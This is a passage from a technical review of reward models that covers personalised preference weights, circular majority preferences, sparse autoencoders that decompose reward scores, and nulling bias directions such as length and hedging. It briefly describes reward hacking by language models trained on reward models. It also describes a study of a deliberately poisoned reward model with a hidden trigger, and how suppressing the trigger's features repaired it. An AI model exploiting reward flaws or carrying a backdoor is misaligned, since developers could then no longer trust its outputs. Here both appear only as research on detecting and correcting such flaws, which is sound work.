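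The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person. A simple way to test how much of it is personal would be to give each new person someone else's weights. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would have to come from something other than matching weights to people.

Disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy only of models that make the same prediction for everyone, so a model with personal weights could in principle exceed that limit. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A shared score can match at most 51% of these choices, but a model with weights for each person could match all of them.

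Learning how people differ also requires data from enough people. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound, part of which remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes. Only adding more people removes that part. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a separately sampled person.

Another option is to predict a person's weights from a description. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) score a response by multiplying a list of facts about the person, such as age and education, by a matrix Θ and then by the features of the response. A child and a science student could then get different explanations of what a star is. With 20 facts and 4,096 features, an unrestricted Θ has 81,920 entries. If only three combinations of facts and features matter, the matrix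 has rank 3 and 12,348 numbers are enough to specify it. Such a model can adapt to someone who has made no comparisons, but it scores a response the same way for everyone with the same description.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to predict a person's next choice from their previous comparisons without fitting new weights. They argue that this is impossible in general when the model is given only which option the person chose, even with unlimited data.

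The proof is about a transformer with one simplified attention layer. That layer can only average the difference vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the choice, and then apply a fixed linear transformation. The average doesn't grow in proportion to the person's weights. If one option leads by one point, the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, is 0.46. If it leads by two points, the average is 0.76, whereas proportional growth would give 0.92. A linear transformation that is right for people with mild preferences will therefore be wrong for people with strong ones.

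This limit comes from the simplified layer, not from the choices themselves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses an option shows how strongly they prefer it, so ordinary logistic regression can recover the person's weights given enough varied comparisons. A more capable transformer could in principle do the same.

Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard decision-making model they use, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the difference in score, so a linear transformation is enough. In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of a small GPT-2 model from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like them.

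Another experiment used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, with five features computed from each person's own food ratings. With 16 previous choices to learn from, adding response times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5%. These experiments measure how much response times help, but they don't compare the adapted model with one shared score.

### Three voters and a circle

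Differences between people can also produce pooled preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose three people compare responses A, B and C. One cares only about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares only about warmth and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares only about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score for each response can't reproduce this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69 points. Reproducing all three majorities would require leads that add up to 2.08, but the score differences around any cycle add up to zero. The model fits best when it gives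 all three responses the same score.

If a model has to rank A, B and C, the best rankings, such as A, B, C, match two of the three majorities and 56% of the individual choices. A model that could represent the circular majorities would match 67% of the choices. A model with separate weights for accuracy, warmth and brevity would match all of them if it was told which person was choosing. So majorities can be circular even when every person has an ordinary reward direction.

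Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how these circles interact with the activations that a reward model uses. They measure how much worse a model's predictions are than the true pooled probabilities and divide this excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model represents responses identically although people distinguish between them. The agreement cost arises when no score can reproduce people's preferences among the responses that the model represents differently.

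In the example, three responses form a circle like the one above. A representation that can't distinguish the first response from the third hides the circle, but also hides that most people prefer the third to the first. Distinguishing all three removes the embedding loss but exposes the circle, which raises the agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues conclude that both very small and very large representations can be suboptimal. They divide the loss correctly, but that division doesn't by itself make richer representations worse. In their example, giving all three responses the same score is best in both cases, so the total loss is identical. More generally, if a richer representation keeps everything in the simpler one, a head can ignore the additions, so with a well-fitted head the agreement loss can't rise by more than the embedding loss falls.

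In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. The extra loss at larger sizes probably comes from how the scores were fitted or estimated. The experiments used general-purpose sentence encoders, so they don't show how often circles affect the activations of real reward models.

### Scores that can go round in a circle

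Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector for each response. In the simplest version, the vectors are a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign. If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula can also produce circular preferences. If A, B and C have vectors of length one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of about 70%. This example needs only two dimensions, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which builds on this model, associates circular preferences with more than two. Larger versions of the model sum the formula over several pairs of coordinates.

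Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets of circular preferences, with 216 to 363 examples each. Their model was right 100% of the time, compared with 50.0 to 62.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. No ranking can get more than 66.7% of the comparisons right in a circle of three, so the reward model was close to its limit on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as similar to random guessing.

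The circles were also artificial. Zhang and colleagues took responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changed which quality decided the winner from one comparison to the next. The experiment shows that their model can represent circles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.

The new model improved accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. The best versions used six and eight dimensions, although two dimensions gave most of the improvement with Gemma. The ability to represent circular preferences probably doesn't explain the gain, because RewardBench compares one better response with one worse response and so doesn't test for them. The prompt-dependent weights in Zhang and colleagues' design don't explain it either, since the two-dimensional Gemma version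 did about as well without them.

Training language models with the new scores had mixed results. After three rounds of training with the 8-billion-parameter version and Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, the language model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 41.5% of comparisons, up from 38.6% with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But its responses were 65% longer. After correcting for length, its win rate was 39.0%, below the 40.4% with the Bradley–Terry model.

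Little direct evidence exists on how common circular preferences are in the data that developers use. They can appear only if people compare at least three responses to the same prompt. Kirin's networks that read both responses together could have represented circular preferences, but on HH-RLHF they had no clear advantage over networks that scored each response separately.

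## Sparse autoencoders: listing the features behind a preference

Unlike PCA, whose components have to be perpendicular, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can in principle recover features stored in superposition, because the directions in its dictionary can overlap and greatly outnumber the dimensions of an activation. If those directions correspond to qualities such as warmth or hedging, a researcher can list the qualities behind a score without deciding beforehand which ones to look for.

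### How an SAE splits a score

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength zᵢ for every feature in the dictionary, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts so that the reconstruction ĥ comes close to h while few features are active. A common way to do this is to minimise

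|h − ĥ|² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where α sets the cost of using features. Other SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the K largest strengths. Nobody tells the SAE what the features should mean. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and usually ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

The encoder and decoder can use different vectors for the same feature, which helps when directions overlap. In the earlier two-dimensional example, correctness has the direction (1, 0) and length has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder can use (1, −0.75) to read correctness and (0, 1.25) to read length. For the padded response, whose activation is (1.2, 1.6), this gives a strength of 2 for length and 0 for correctness, compared with the 1.2 we got by projecting onto the correctness direction.

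To split a reward model's score, replace h in r = w·h + b with ĥ + ε, where ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

r = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·ε + constant

Each feature contributes its strength times the dot product of its direction with the reward direction. With w = (0.8, 0.4), length contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the padded response, which is its whole score. The score gap between two responses splits by feature in the same way.

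This split applies at the final layer, apart from the rescaling before the head. At earlier layers it misses the same effects as attribution, so researchers have to remove a feature and measure how much the score changes.

### Early experiments

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, applied SAEs to small language models they had trained on feedback. For two of the training tasks, Llama 3 8B rewrote texts to be better or worse by the standard used in training. Linear probes on the SAEs' outputs distinguished the two kinds of rewrite at least 99.8% of the time, and one principal component accounted for 97% of the variance in the probes' inputs. These results are consistent with a single preference direction, but Llama wrote the texts to differ in one respect, and such texts could produce one dominant direction even in a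 model with many preference features.

The probes did much worse on a finer task, in which the reward depended on how positive each word was. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards for individual words was below 0.1 in all three models. When Marks and colleagues removed the features that GPT-4 had linked to this task, one model's average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 and another's stayed at 1.43.

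In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model, using 32,000 features per layer. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on data from HH-RLHF. The researchers took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, estimated every feature's effect on the score, and removed the 300 most promising features one at a time.

Many of the influential features looked superficial. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the score, and features for polite exchanges raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the relevant features usually eliminated only part of such score differences. The reward model was weak and the pairs were extreme, so better reward models may rely on more sensible features.

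### Reward models that score features directly

Instead of analysing a finished reward model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an SAE inside one. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using activations from the ends of sentences in ordinary web text. They then discarded the layers above it, froze the encoder and attached a linear head to the features. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining layers of the language model on 80,000 preference pairs. The resulting model, SARM, computes

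r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …,

where each feature has its own learned weight. Its dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. SARM has no decoder, so its score has no term for reconstruction error.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while the Skywork reward model that Nadaf studied scored 71.8. Most of SARM's lead came from the category that tests how a model handles several equally good answers, where it scored 79.6 to Skywork's 71.7. SARM did slightly worse on factuality and safety. A reward model can evidently compute its score as a sum over sparse features without losing overall accuracy.

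An ordinary reward model may not work this way, and SARM's features may not be separate qualities. The layers below the encoder kept changing during reward training, so they could have learned to activate the features in whatever pattern predicted people's choices. In principle, they could spread a single judgment of quality over many features. The feature descriptions are also approximate. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations, but it was also active on a stock offer to answer further questions.

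As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, which scored 68.4. The SAE scored 5.2 points higher, so a large set of arbitrary units achieved most of the SAE's score. Attaching an ordinary linear head to the same half-depth model would test the SAE more directly.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer directions and doesn't change the language model. It starts from published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and calculates how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses. It keeps the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small neural network then predicts a score from the activation's projections onto those 256 directions.

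With Gemma 2 9B and roughly 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM was about as accurate as the same kind of network trained on the whole activation, which Liu and colleagues call DenseRM:

| Input to the network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto 256 selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
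| SAE feature strengths | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole activation (DenseRM) | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones. This is not very surprising, because a few hundred varied projections keep much of the information in an activation, whatever their directions. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues selected fewer than 128 features of each kind and hardly improved when they selected more. This network therefore needed 256 projections to recover the information, but that doesn't mean people judge safety by 256 qualities.

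The selected directions may have been more useful for training. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter training pairs that a language model had generated, then trained the language model on the pairs that remained. Filtering with SparseRM gave better results than filtering with DenseRM, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the selected features changing less between the original data and the generated responses. The differences are small, but we would expect such an advantage if the features were closer to what people care about than the rest of the activation is.

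### Testing features by changing the training data

A feature that represents safety should help identify the training pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested this on reward models built from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features and ranked the features by the difference between their activity on chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and 32 features received the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's exactly over 80% of the time.

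Shi and colleagues used these features to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, reversed the labels on some of them and trained new reward models. They compared this with reversing random pairs and with reversing the pairs that had the largest score gaps. The table shows RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
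| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 0.5%, chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing pairs chosen using the safety features greatly reduced the safety score and left the chat score intact. Deleting the 4% of pairs that scored as least safe on those features raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. The larger model gave similar results.

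The features clearly carry information about safety that the overall score doesn't. This fits a reward model with separate features for safety and general quality, but it also fits one with a single quality feature, since retraining on the reversed pairs could change how the model evaluates answers to harmful requests without changing how it evaluates ordinary chat. A linear probe for safety might have found the same pairs, and comparing it with the SAE would show whether the SAE was necessary.

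One of SAFER's examples shows why feature descriptions need checking. The top-ranked feature was more active on chosen responses, which are usually the safer ones, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature more likely responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm.

### Features behind contradictory preferences

Reward models sometimes reverse their preference when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes this to brittle features, which help to predict preferences but change too easily. It tests four reward models on pairs that they ranked correctly at first but wrongly after the text changed. The changes were paraphrases, added phrases and, for a deliberately poisoned model, a hidden trigger in the prompt.

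A small neural network distinguished paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy using SAE features from layer 12 of a Skywork model, but with only 50.9% accuracy using raw activations. This gap is puzzling because the SAE computes its features from those same activations and can't add information to them.

The likely explanation is that the network received differences between the two responses. Suppose a feature counts as active only when its strength is above 1. The SAE turns raw strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 into 1.5 and 0, so the difference becomes 1.5. It leaves strengths of 3 and 2 unchanged, so the difference stays at 1. The raw difference is 1 in both cases, so applying the threshold before subtracting preserves information that the raw difference loses. The paper reports that SAE features also beat several other baselines, but the best comparison would be a network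 that receives both full activations.

Detecting a change is also much easier than repairing its effect. The more successful of two repair methods learns a correction to the score from the SAE features. On the Skywork model, it restored the right preference in 81.3% of the HH-RLHF pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased ones. Suppressing a fixed set of suspicious features repaired 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs but made 14.2% of the unaltered pairs wrong. So the features that reveal a paraphrase mostly aren't enough to explain why the score changed. But suppressing the hidden trigger's features restored 95.1% of the affected HH-RLHF preferences, probably because a fixed trigger activates a few specific features, while a paraphrase makes small changes to many.

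### What preference datasets contain

The most detailed list of features behind human preferences comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and upvotes on Reddit. They used text embeddings rather than a reward model's activations. These embeddings are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes to represent a text's meaning, so the results describe the responses and choices in the datasets, not what any reward model computes.

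For each pair of responses, Movva and colleagues subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, then trained a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset. Each SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's strength can be positive or negative, depending on which response has more of the quality the feature represents. They had a language model describe each feature and kept the descriptions that predicted the feature's strength on new pairs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for the difference in length.

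They also trained a reward model on each dataset to find out how much these features explain. The table gives the AUROC for five datasets. The last column is the SAE features' margin over chance (0.5) divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Reward model | Whole embedding | SAE features | Share explained by SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
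| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, 32 features account for two-thirds of what a reward model can predict. Most of the shortfall comes from the embeddings, since the whole embedding achieves only 77% of the reward model's margin. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies a similar method to six datasets, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal.

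These numbers probably make preferences look simpler than they are. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might dominate people's choices on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The remaining features mostly concern style, tone, topic and willingness to answer. A list for all chatbot prompts would have to include accuracy.

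Some evidence suggests that the features match people's own reasons. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset sometimes explained their choices, and 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for random inactive features.

#### The same feature with opposite signs

Some features raise a response's chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 response pairs from each dataset and had a language model judge which response in each pair had more of a given feature. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Refusing a request reduced a response's win rate on LMArena by 31 percentage points, while HH-RLHF annotators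 tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests.

These conflicts fit the hypothesis that weights change with the prompt or the person, but they can't show which is responsible, because the datasets differ in prompts, participants and the models that wrote the responses.

When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the response's, the AUROC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average across datasets rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. Kirin's nonlinear networks also beat linear probes on HH-RLHF. Weights that depend on the prompt could explain both results.

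Even within one dataset, a feature's weight can be misleading. Mentioning environmental sustainability reduced a response's win rate on Community Alignment by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. In the examples, the responses brought up sustainability when people had asked about something else, such as what to wear to a formal event. The annotators may have disliked the irrelevance. A reward model that learned a fixed penalty for sustainability would also apply it when the topic is relevant.

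As in SAFER, researchers can use the features to find influential training pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data got 46.2% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, up from 8.9% (guessing would give 25%). Its performance on other questions stayed about the same.

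#### Different weights for different annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies between annotators. The weight that varied most was for using prose instead of bulleted lists. It averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. The next most variable weights had standard deviations of about 0.22, and the least variable had 0.07.

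They then gave each annotator a personal weight for the prose feature and kept all the other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per annotator, the AUROC on new conversations rose by 1.1%, a small gain from a single feature that people can understand. Named features let a developer personalise formatting without also personalising politics, which is harder with LoRe because its personal weights apply to learned directions with no descriptions.

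### Why an SAE always returns many features

An SAE's long list of features is weak evidence that preference consists of many features, because an SAE would return a long list even if preference were one direction. It is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including topic, wording and grammar. Nearly every direction it learns has some projection onto w, so nearly every active feature contributes something to the score.

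An SAE can also split one feature into several. Suppose a reward model represents overall quality along q, essays along e and code along p, which are perpendicular vectors of length one. A good essay then has the activation q + e. An SAE could represent it with two features, quality and essay, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single "good essay" feature that points along q + e, with a strength of about 1.41 because q + e has length √2. The training penalty favours the smaller total. If the dictionary is large enough, the SAE may therefore list "good essay" and "good code" as separate features, even though the model has only one quality feature.

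The same penalty can merge separate features. If correct responses are usually long, the SAE can reduce the total strength it needs by learning one feature for "correct and long". With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the combined vector is (1.6, 0.8), which needs a strength of 1.79 instead of the total of 2 that separate features need. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can learn such combinations, as well as features that aren't in the data. The list can therefore be too long or too short.

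Real SAEs do seem to split features. In the 2024 experiment on a reward model, separate features responded to different parts of a web address, such as "https" and the slash after ".com", and their directions were more similar than expected by chance. Movva and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16 to 128 features and found that larger ones predicted people's choices no better. On the Community Alignment dataset, however, a dictionary of 32 features had 24 that were distinct and easy to describe, and one of 128 had 72, so the list of preferences tripled in length with no gain in accuracy.

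Training an SAE makes the reconstruction error ε small overall, but this error affects the score only through w·ε. If responses differ far more in topic than in quality, an SAE can reconstruct nearly all of the variation and still lose much of the score gap. Running the reward model's head on the reconstructed activations shows whether it still ranks responses correctly. One can also train the SAE to preserve score gaps as well as activations.

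Simpler methods often predict preferences as well as SAEs or better. DenseRM matched or slightly exceeded SparseRM's accuracy on all three tasks. In Movva and colleagues' study, a logistic regression on the whole embedding beat the SAE features on all five datasets in the table. This is expected because an SAE discards information. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

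Individual neurons may also be a good alternative to SAE features. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap argue against superposition in neurons, and their argument may also hold in reward models. If it does, researchers could split an MLP's contribution to the score exactly among its neurons, with no reconstruction error and no dictionary size to choose. But attention also writes to the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special role, so neurons can't provide a complete list. The architecture also sets the number of neurons, so that number is no better a measure of how many preferences there are than the size of an SAE's dictionary.

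SAEs still have advantages despite these criticisms, mainly that people can understand their features. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with PCA, language models could reliably describe an average of only 4.9 of 32 components, compared with 19.6 of 32 SAE features. SAEs with different random seeds also found similar features on HH-RLHF, and so did an SAE that used a different embedding model. The experiments with reversed labels show that some features pick out the data that teach a particular preference. These are good reasons to use an SAE to discover what might matter, but the number of features it lists doesn't measure how many a reward model uses.

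### What accuracy against the number of features would show

A better approach than counting features is to add them one at a time, starting with the most useful, and record how often they predict the right choice. If one feature predicts as well as all of them, a single quality feature becomes more plausible. If accuracy rises slowly, several features seem necessary, although feature splitting can produce almost the same slow rise.

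Suppose choices contain no noise. In one reward model, a single quality feature determines every choice. In another, ten independent features have equal weight, and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. In a third case, the model has one quality feature, but the SAE has split it across ten equally common topics, so that only one of the ten resulting features is active for any pair. The expected accuracies are:

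| Features used | One quality feature | Ten separate features | One quality feature, split by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With real data, the last two columns would be hard to tell apart, but drawing a separate curve for each topic would help. If the SAE has split a single quality feature, one feature should be enough within each topic, whereas with ten separate features, accuracy should still rise slowly. The directions of the SAE features would also help, since "good essay" and "good code" share the component q and would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in the example above. But features that strongly affect the score will be somewhat similar anyway, because directions that both align with w tend to align with each other.

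If the features' weights change with the prompt, the curve will flatten below the reward model's level, because a fixed sum of features will predict people's choices less well no matter how many features it includes. This may be part of the reason SAE features explain so little of HH-RLHF, though information missing from the embeddings could have the same effect.

Existing results don't settle whether preference is one direction or many features. SparseRM's accuracy levels off at 256 directions, and Movva and colleagues found no gain beyond 16 features, but the two studies used different representations, dictionaries and tasks. It would be more informative to train SAEs of several sizes on the final layer of an ordinary reward model and plot, for each topic, the share of the model's choices reproduced against the number of features used, with random directions and principal components for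 comparison. If one feature per topic reproduced nearly all of the choices at every dictionary size, that would be much better evidence for a single quality feature than the reward direction itself.

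## Removing one quality from a reward model without damaging the rest

If a reward model represents length separately from correctness, a developer should be able to remove length from the score without changing the credit for correctness. If the two are entangled, removing one should damage the other. Developers also have a practical reason to try this, because a language model trained on a reward model learns to exploit whatever the reward model overvalues, which is known as reward hacking.

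Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a simple recipe. They collect activations from responses that have a quality and from responses that lack it, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. This gives a difference-of-means probe p. They then null it:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes everything along p, and smaller values remove only part of it. When several probes are nulled at once, they are first made perpendicular, because otherwise the formula would remove their overlap more than once.

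They null the probe direction p at the final layer. In a reward model with a linear head, this is the same as replacing the reward direction w with w − (w·p)p. The new reward direction is perpendicular to p, so the two groups of examples used to build the probe have the same average score. Because this result is guaranteed, the method has to be tested by its effects on other data and other qualities.

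### What nulling costs in the two-dimensional example

In the earlier example, correctness has the direction (1, 0), length has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the reward direction is w = (0.8, 0.4). One unit of length adds w·p = 0.8 points. Nulling length gives

(0.8, 0.4) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24).

Once the length direction is removed, a unit of length adds nothing to the reward. But a unit of correctness adds only 0.32 points, down from 0.8, because the correctness direction partly overlaps with the length direction.

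The reward direction (0.8, −0.6) also gives no reward for length, but it keeps the full 0.8 for correctness. We get it by subtracting 0.8 × (0, 1.25) from w, where (0, 1.25) is the vector that measures length independently of correctness. Finding that vector requires the directions of both qualities, whereas nulling requires only the length direction.

With two qualities, the loss doesn't affect rankings, since (0.8, −0.6) is 2.5 times (0.32, −0.24), but with a third it can. Suppose the model also represents warmth along a perpendicular direction and gives it 0.4 points per unit. Before nulling, a unit of correctness was worth twice as much as a unit of warmth. Afterwards it is worth 0.32 points, less than warmth's 0.4, so a warm wrong answer can score higher than a cold correct one.

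### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from Skywork's newer V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used three answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of a set of school math problems: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The probe is the difference between the padded and unpadded correct answers, so correctness stays fixed. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

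| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after nulling | Padded, before | Padded, after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model favoured padding, while the four newer models penalised it, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length. Nulling removes the effect of length on the score, whether positive or negative, so the same formula corrected both errors. The newer models gained 2 to 19 points on padded answers and lost almost nothing on concise ones. The DeBERTa model fell below chance, which suggests that its apparent skill on padded answers was only a preference for long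 text.

On other data, from RewardBench 2, nulling lowered the correlation between score and response length only in the DeBERTa model, from 0.611 to 0.067. That model picks the best response only 26.4% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. In the other four models the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues think it rose because nulling removed a penalty on long responses. This fits the math results, but nobody knows what the correlation should be, because longer responses may be better on this benchmark.

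The rest of the models' judgment was mostly unaffected. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after nulling length, and was also 69.3% after nulling length, position, hedging and stated confidence together. Fein and colleagues treat any loss below five points as acceptable, which is generous because the benchmark's top five models are only about five points apart. Nulling length lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 1.9 points.

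A small loss in accuracy is informative only if the nulled direction substantially affected the score, since removing a random direction from thousands would also do little harm. The hedging direction, at least, did. In one Skywork model, nulling it reduced the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, yet accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. As in the two-dimensional example, the gap shrank but the ranking barely changed, so the remaining directions must contain much of the same information about quality.

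For the hedging probe, Fein and colleagues compared direct answers with the same answers preceded by a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Before nulling, hedging a correct answer made the models 22.6 points less likely, on average, to prefer it to an incorrect one. After nulling, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point decrease to a 3.6-point increase.

Nulling also exposed an effect that depends on whether the model ranks the correct answer first. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it ranked that answer first. After nulling, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it ranked the answer first and 33.7% when it didn't. The single direction accounted for the average penalty on hedging, but not for how the reward for hedging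 varied with the model's ranking of the answer.

A related experiment shows that the same quality can be separable in one reward model but not in another. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it had chosen the right answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in the Skywork Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in the Skywork Llama model. The two models share a training procedure but are built on different language models. In the Llama model, the confidence directions evidently contained useful information about correctness. Removing only half of the component left that model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353.

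Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in a list, responded least consistently of the three to nulling. Nulling reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the DeBERTa model on math questions. The standard deviation barely changed in the Skywork Qwen 0.6B model (17.2 to 16.0) or the Skywork Llama model (7.6 to 7.7).

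### Nulling twice

Fein and colleagues divide biases into simple ones, which a linear fix can reduce, and complex ones, which are hard to reduce this way. To check this division, they trained a logistic regression to separate two groups of activations, removed its direction from the activations, and trained a second classifier on what remained. If a single direction holds all the information that separates the groups, the second classifier should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The ranges below cover the five reward models.

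| Groups to separate | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Padded and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles of language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Length in the Skywork Qwen 0.6B model is the clearest exception among the supposedly simple biases, since the second classifier still reached 0.77. Fein and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents length along several directions. That is possible, but even if length has only one direction, nulling a vector that predicts it well can leave part of it behind.

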